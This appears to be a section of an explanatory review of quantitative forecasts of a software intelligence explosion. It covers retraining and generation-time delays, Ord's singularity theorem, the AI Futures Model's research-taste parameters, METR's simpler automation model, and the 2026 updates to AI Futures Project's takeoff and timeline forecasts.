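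Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, estimates how much speeding up training this way would delay the acceleration. He assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling. With six doublings needed instead of five, acceleration takes about 20% longer. This assumes that the company can spread a training run over more chips without losing efficiency. If it cannot, the delay could be much longer.

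Davidson and Houlden's later median values imply even slower acceleration, with the pace doubling once for every 20 doublings of software. An extra doubling adds only 5% to that, which helps explain why including retraining hardly changed their results. With r = 4, the pace doubles after about 4.4 doublings of software, so an extra doubling makes acceleration 22% slower.

The cost is higher if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs. Davidson tested this with a simple model in which software progress starts about ten times faster than today. He calculated how many months it would take for software to become infinite:

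| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer. The delay is worst at the beginning, because the first AI's training already used 100 days' worth of compute from all the available chips, so a few more weeks add little. Davidson concluded that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes three months when AI takes over the research. But his model runs until the level of software becomes infinite, and both takeoff forecasts involve only a finite improvement.

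### Generations instead of continuous growth

Ord examined the same delay mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An AI has to build a successor before the successor can do any research, and Ord calls the time each such cycle takes the generation time. Growth equations leave this delay out because they treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next.

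His singularity theorem says that ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
- Ability eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue.

A 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed passes every finite level before then.

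Whether ability becomes infinite in a finite time depends on how long the generations take, and hardly at all on how much each one improves. If infinitely many generations took four years in total, ability would become infinite after four years even if each AI were only one unit better than the last. But if every generation took at least a day, there would be at most 365 in a year, and ability would remain finite however large the finite gain from each one.

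Growth can still be faster than exponential. Forethought's median values show this if each generation takes three months and the AIs' ability stays constant until the next model is ready:

1. The first AIs make research eight times faster. In three months they do two human-only years of work, which raises the research stock from 1.4 years to 3.4.
2. The multiplier grows as the stock to the power r, which is 1.2. The second generation's multiplier is therefore 8 × (3.44/1.44)^1.2, or 23.
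3. The second generation does 5.7 human-only years of work in its three months, and the third has a multiplier of 73.
4. The third generation does 18 human-only years of work, and the fourth has a multiplier of 274.

The multiplier rises 2.8-fold, then 3.2-fold, then 3.7-fold. This growth is faster than exponential because r is above one, but the multiplier remains finite after any number of generations. In the continuous equation with the same r, software becomes infinite after 11 months.

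Doubling times can therefore be misleading. If each generation improves by a larger factor than the last, the average doubling time shrinks towards zero even when every generation takes three months. Growth rates have the same problem. In Ord's example, an ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continues, the ability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. No measurement over a limited period can establish that a singularity is coming, because that depends on how generation times behave later.

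### What generation time does to a one-year takeoff

A one-year takeoff does not require infinite software, so Ord's theorem does not rule it out. Generation time still affects how much progress fits into the year. This table extends the calculation above to other cases, leaving out Forethought's ceiling on software and counting progress only when the company has built it into a finished model:

| Progress to be made | Continuous improvement | One-month generations | Three-month generations |
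|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of AI progress, r = 1.2 | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Ten years of AI progress, r = 4 | 2.4 months | 6 months | 12 months |

With r = 1.2, three-month generations double the length of the takeoff, but three years of progress still fit into one year. With r = 4, they make the takeoff five times longer. Generation time therefore matters most for the extreme forecasts. Software could double in under ten minutes only if each improvement cycle also took minutes, which is too short for a new training run.

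These delays are probably too long for scaffolding and other improvements that the company can use immediately. They could be too short for new training methods, because in the calculation a discovery made on the last day of a generation can go into the next model, but a company would have to settle on most of its methods before training began.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, and Agent-5 two months after that. These dates do not require extremely short generations. But the multiplier rises from 4 to 25 before Agent-4 arrives, so much of the early acceleration has to come from improving Agent-3 without training a replacement from scratch.

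Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. An AI might rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improved, and better pretraining takes months. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while companies shortened generation times, continue at a high but constant growth rate once they could shorten them no further, and then level off. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because these could show how much longer progress can keep accelerating.

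## The model with which AI 2027's authors replaced their own

AI 2027's takeoff calculation left out growth in compute and had no equation linking research to the progress multiplier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, a semi-endogenous growth model in which AI automates coding first and the choice of experiments later. With the median inputs, r is only about 0.79, so better AI researchers no longer make progress accelerate when the stock of chips is fixed. Even so, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median.

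### From automated coding to full automation

The new model covers the years before AI automates coding and the takeoff afterwards. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster and more numerous than the human staff.

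AI's research taste then catches up with the best human researcher's, and the company no longer needs human researchers. This milestone has the same name as in AI 2027, the superhuman AI researcher, but no longer requires thirty times the speed and thirty times the numbers. After that, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The same equations apply throughout. At each moment the simulation goes through five steps:

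1. Work out how much coding the company's people and AIs can do together. The share of coding tasks that AI can handle rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as only about ten times as much speed.
2. Combine coding with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, X. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, so fast coding only partly makes up for a shortage of chips.
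3. Multiply X by research taste, T, which measures how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. Update software, using dS/dt ∝ T · X · S^(1−β).
5. Multiply software by training compute to get effective compute, which determines how good the AIs are at coding and research in the next moment.

This structure accounts for part of the objection that experiment compute is scarce. Even unlimited coding would speed up research by only a finite factor, between 2 and 201 (90% interval). This cap doesn't apply to taste, which makes every experiment more valuable instead of replacing experiments. Taste also has an upper limit, but the model's AIs usually reach superintelligence before that limit slows them much. Once coding is fast, more coding adds little, so a long acceleration has to come from taste.

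### When better taste is enough

AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for acceleration that comes from taste alone. Suppose AI does all the research while coding and compute stay fixed. X is then constant, and effective compute rises only when software improves. If each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste, T is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of software is:

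(dS/dt)/S ∝ S^(m − β)

This is the earlier equation for automated research with m in place of λα. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, that is, if m is larger than β. The returns parameter r is m/β.

The progress multiplier, which the authors now call uplift, is proportional to taste in this case, so the earlier formula for its doubling ratio becomes:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

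The published calculation for the median case is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), so β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. If the two values were swapped, progress would slow down whenever taste improved quickly, which makes no sense. These values give b ≈ 1.2 and r = 0.248/0.315, or 0.79.

With these values, software has to become about 16 times better for taste to double, and by then ideas are 2.4 times harder to find. Dividing the doubled taste by 2.4 gives a growth rate 83% as high as before, so each doubling of the multiplier takes 20% longer than the last. In AI 2027, the multiplier rises 80-fold between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence. That rise takes 11 times as long as its first doubling at b = 1.2, compared with less than three times as long at AI 2027's average ratio of about 0.67.

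*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has a median r of 1.2, and the two models differ on both parts of that ratio. Davidson and Houlden's inputs imply that ten times more effective compute makes research four times faster, while ideas get 3.2 times harder to find. In the AI Futures Model, the same gain makes research taste only 1.8 times better, but ideas get only 2.1 times harder to find. The 1.8 figure leaves out extra copies and faster coding, which Davidson and Houlden count as labour, so part of the gap between 1.8 and four comes from what each model includes. The 1.8 is also close to the 2.2 that Davidson got when he checked his own estimate by another method.

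### How many runs accelerate

Results vary widely around the median case. When the simulation draws its inputs at random, 38% of runs meet the taste-only condition for acceleration. In 17% of runs, b is below 0.7, which requires an r above about 2 and makes the acceleration at least as strong as in AI 2027's median case.

AI Futures Project attributes most of the change since AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. The old model already included an explicit guess about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and the project considers its new β fairly favourable to acceleration. With that β, lowering b to 0.7 would require taste to improve about two and a half times as much per doubling of effective compute as the project now estimates.

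In 38% of runs, the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median of about a year. The share of runs that accelerate is also 38%, but these are not all the same runs. Only 17% of runs have a b as low as AI 2027's, so more than half of the fast runs must be fast for some other reason.

### Why takeoffs can be fast with r below one

A preliminary investigation by AI Futures Project suggested that growth in compute was the main reason. AI 2027's calculation froze OpenBrain's compute in March 2027, but in the new model the company keeps buying chips during the takeoff.

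The equation shows why this matters so much when r is only slightly below one. With the median values, each doubling of software lowers its growth rate by about 4.5%. Doubling training compute improves the AIs' taste and raises the growth rate by 19%, enough to offset 3.7 doublings of software. If experiment compute also doubles, and experiments are the bottleneck, the company's experiments yield up to 57% more, and the two gains together offset about 13 doublings. A company that doubles its compute within a year can therefore make a great deal of software progress before worsening returns slow it down.

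The takeoff's speed also depends on when it happens, because the model has compute growing more slowly in later decades. In one test, the step from automated coder to superintelligence took 2.7 years with the default inputs but about four years if coding automation arrived only in 2040. Changing different inputs to produce the same delay gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the later date itself slowed the takeoff.

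Automated coding also contributes, but less as the company runs short of compute for experiments. As in the older forecasts, a high starting speed can make up for an r below one, because superintelligence requires only a finite amount of progress.

Growing compute also removes most of the centuries-long takeoffs that AI 2027's simulation produced. If software progress stalls, the company can wait for more chips. The new model therefore gives less probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

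### Adjustments by judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't take the model's output as their final forecast. Lifland made these changes to the time from automated coder to superintelligence:

| Takeoff shorter than | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The 26% is lower than the 38% above partly because this takeoff starts from the automated coder, the weaker milestone.

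Lifland made the change mainly because the model leaves out AI's potential to speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer than software research, so they mostly affect the chance of a takeoff within three years. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model would on average make the takeoff slower, but gives the other considerations more weight.

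Only the shift towards research with fewer experiments is a reason to expect more software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Faster chip production would shorten the takeoff without raising r. So Lifland can think that software progress alone probably won't accelerate and still expect superintelligence within three years of the automated coder.

Kokotajlo shifted his forecast in the same direction, but he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when coding will be automated. In December 2025 he wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one input, and that he expected little such evidence within a year. He also wanted to think more about steps that AIs cannot do in parallel, because the model treats experiment compute as the main bottleneck.

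### The evidence on research taste

The estimate of m combines how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's with how quickly AIs move up that scale as effective compute grows. The model uses a factor of 3.7 for the gap in taste, with the best researcher about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. To estimate how quickly AIs move up the scale, AI Futures Project looked at how quickly they had passed through the human range on various other measures.

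This evidence is very indirect, because none of it measures how well an AI chooses experiments, and an AI can move through the human range much faster on one task than on another. Research taste may improve slowly because feedback on research takes so long to arrive. But AI companies have only recently had a strong reason to train for taste, so it could also improve faster than AI has on other tasks in the past.

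The model then extends the scale far beyond any person by assuming that each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. A superintelligent researcher is two more jumps of 3.1 standard deviations above the best human, which puts it 9.3 above the median. Its taste is therefore 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's. Fewer than one person in 10^20 would be that far above the median, so no survey of real researchers can show whether the factor is right. AI Futures Project defines the scale by imagining researchers sampled from parallel Earths.

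AI 2027 extrapolated in much the same way from a survey of eight people. The new model improves on this by tying each jump in taste to the effective compute it requires, so its returns follow from stated inputs. But m is still mostly a judgement, and r is proportional to it, so r would be slightly above one if m were 30% higher.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, METR published a model by Thomas Kwa with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa admired the larger model's detail but thought its many assumptions made it harder to understand and easier to fit to the wrong pattern. He also objected to its dependence on the time-horizon curve. He found it somewhat arbitrary that the model's coding automation curve levels off at 105% of tasks, which guarantees that AI eventually does all of them.

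His model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E₅₀))

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute.

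The first equation assumes that people concentrate on whatever AI cannot do and that automated tasks never slow them down. Each remaining task then gets twice as many people if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as many if it does 99%. But labour has only 12–35% of the weight in research, so with α = 0.2 that hundredfold increase makes research 2.5 times faster.

Kwa drew his inputs from ranges based on other models and on asking people he knew. In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. In most runs, by 2035 software is at least a thousand times more efficient and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Growth in compute contributes more to that output than growth in labour does. The results depend most on β and v.

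Kwa's deliberately cautious assumptions rule out acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. As f approaches 1, the labour term L/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(αv − β), so r = αv/β, and acceleration requires r to exceed 1. The most favourable values in his ranges, α = 0.35, v = 0.67 and β = 0.3, give an r of 0.78.

The model shows that a forecast of enormous progress by 2035 doesn't require an r above one or fully automated research, as long as compute keeps growing. It isn't evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because it leaves out what would drive one. In the model, AI never automates the last few tasks, and superhuman taste isn't included. Kwa says the model forecasts when AI will automate research, and that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

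The two models also treat scarce compute differently. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. Lifland objected that infinite compute would then produce infinite progress with the same staff, which he found implausible. Kwa replied that this didn't seem so implausible, since a company with infinite compute might build superintelligence within weeks. The ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in Kwa's runs, too little for the choice of formula to affect most results. The choice could matter a great deal in a software intelligence explosion, where labour increases much more.

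### Forecasts of arrival in 2026

Most of AI Futures Project's 2026 updates concern when automated research will arrive. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). AI's time horizon had been doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he now thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year rather than three.

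Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced the forecast's dependence on time horizons in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding two other ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

Kokotajlo's median inputs illustrate the uplift method. He put present uplift at 2, which is 1 above normal speed, and thought this excess doubled every five months. He expected an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20, or an excess of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the same people chose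 the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

A larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029.

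This forecast depends heavily on how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes. Giving AI 80% of the credit, as METR did, implies that AI produced a speed-up of about 1.7. If AI deserved only half the credit, as Tadepalli's argument about extra compute suggests, the speed-up would be about 1.4. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. Many people were sceptical, but others also moved their forecasts earlier.

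### Forecasts of takeoff speed in 2026

The February comparison applies to takeoff speed only if progress lags the scenario by the same proportion throughout. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a takeoff that takes a year in AI 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the 2025 data don't test whether automated research would lag by the same proportion as human research.

The April update hardly changed the expected takeoff speed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task moved about a year and a half earlier, but their dates for the automated coder moved earlier by roughly the same amount.

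In August, AI Futures Project made two changes to the takeoff model, with opposing effects. One was to simulate the training run of the leading AI, so that software improvements now help only once a company has trained a model with them. This makes the takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The idea came from research for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

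The other change made research taste improve faster. P-Zero Research, a new organisation, had tested AI's research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and in its preliminary results Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. Lifland raised both of his inputs for taste in response. The evidence also influenced Brendan Halstead, a co-author who published his own estimates for the first time. Kokotajlo did not change his values because they were already high enough.

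These inputs give an approximate r for each author. The calculation keeps β at December's 0.315 and assumes that December's m came from Lifland's earlier inputs:

| Median inputs | Improvement rate of AI taste | Best researcher's taste compared with the median | r | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.91 | 1.07 |
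| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 times | 1.19 | 0.89 |

The three authors use the same model, but their values of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Kokotajlo's almost equals Forethought's 1.2, and all three are below 1.56, the lowest r in AI 2027's median case. The evidence behind the August changes is hard to assess because P-Zero Research had not published its results when the authors used them. Tasks with checkable answers may be a poor guide to open-ended research, where judging the answer is part of the skill.

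Halstead added two rough corrections. He gave a 25% chance that unknown delays prevent any takeoff shorter than six months, and he imposed a random maximum length on takeoffs to allow for AI that speeds up chip production.

The November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 could also affect the expected takeoff speed. In the December 2025 model, early automation and strong acceleration tend to go together, partly because AIs that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo has doubts about this link and suggested that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated far more compute by the time AI could use it for research.
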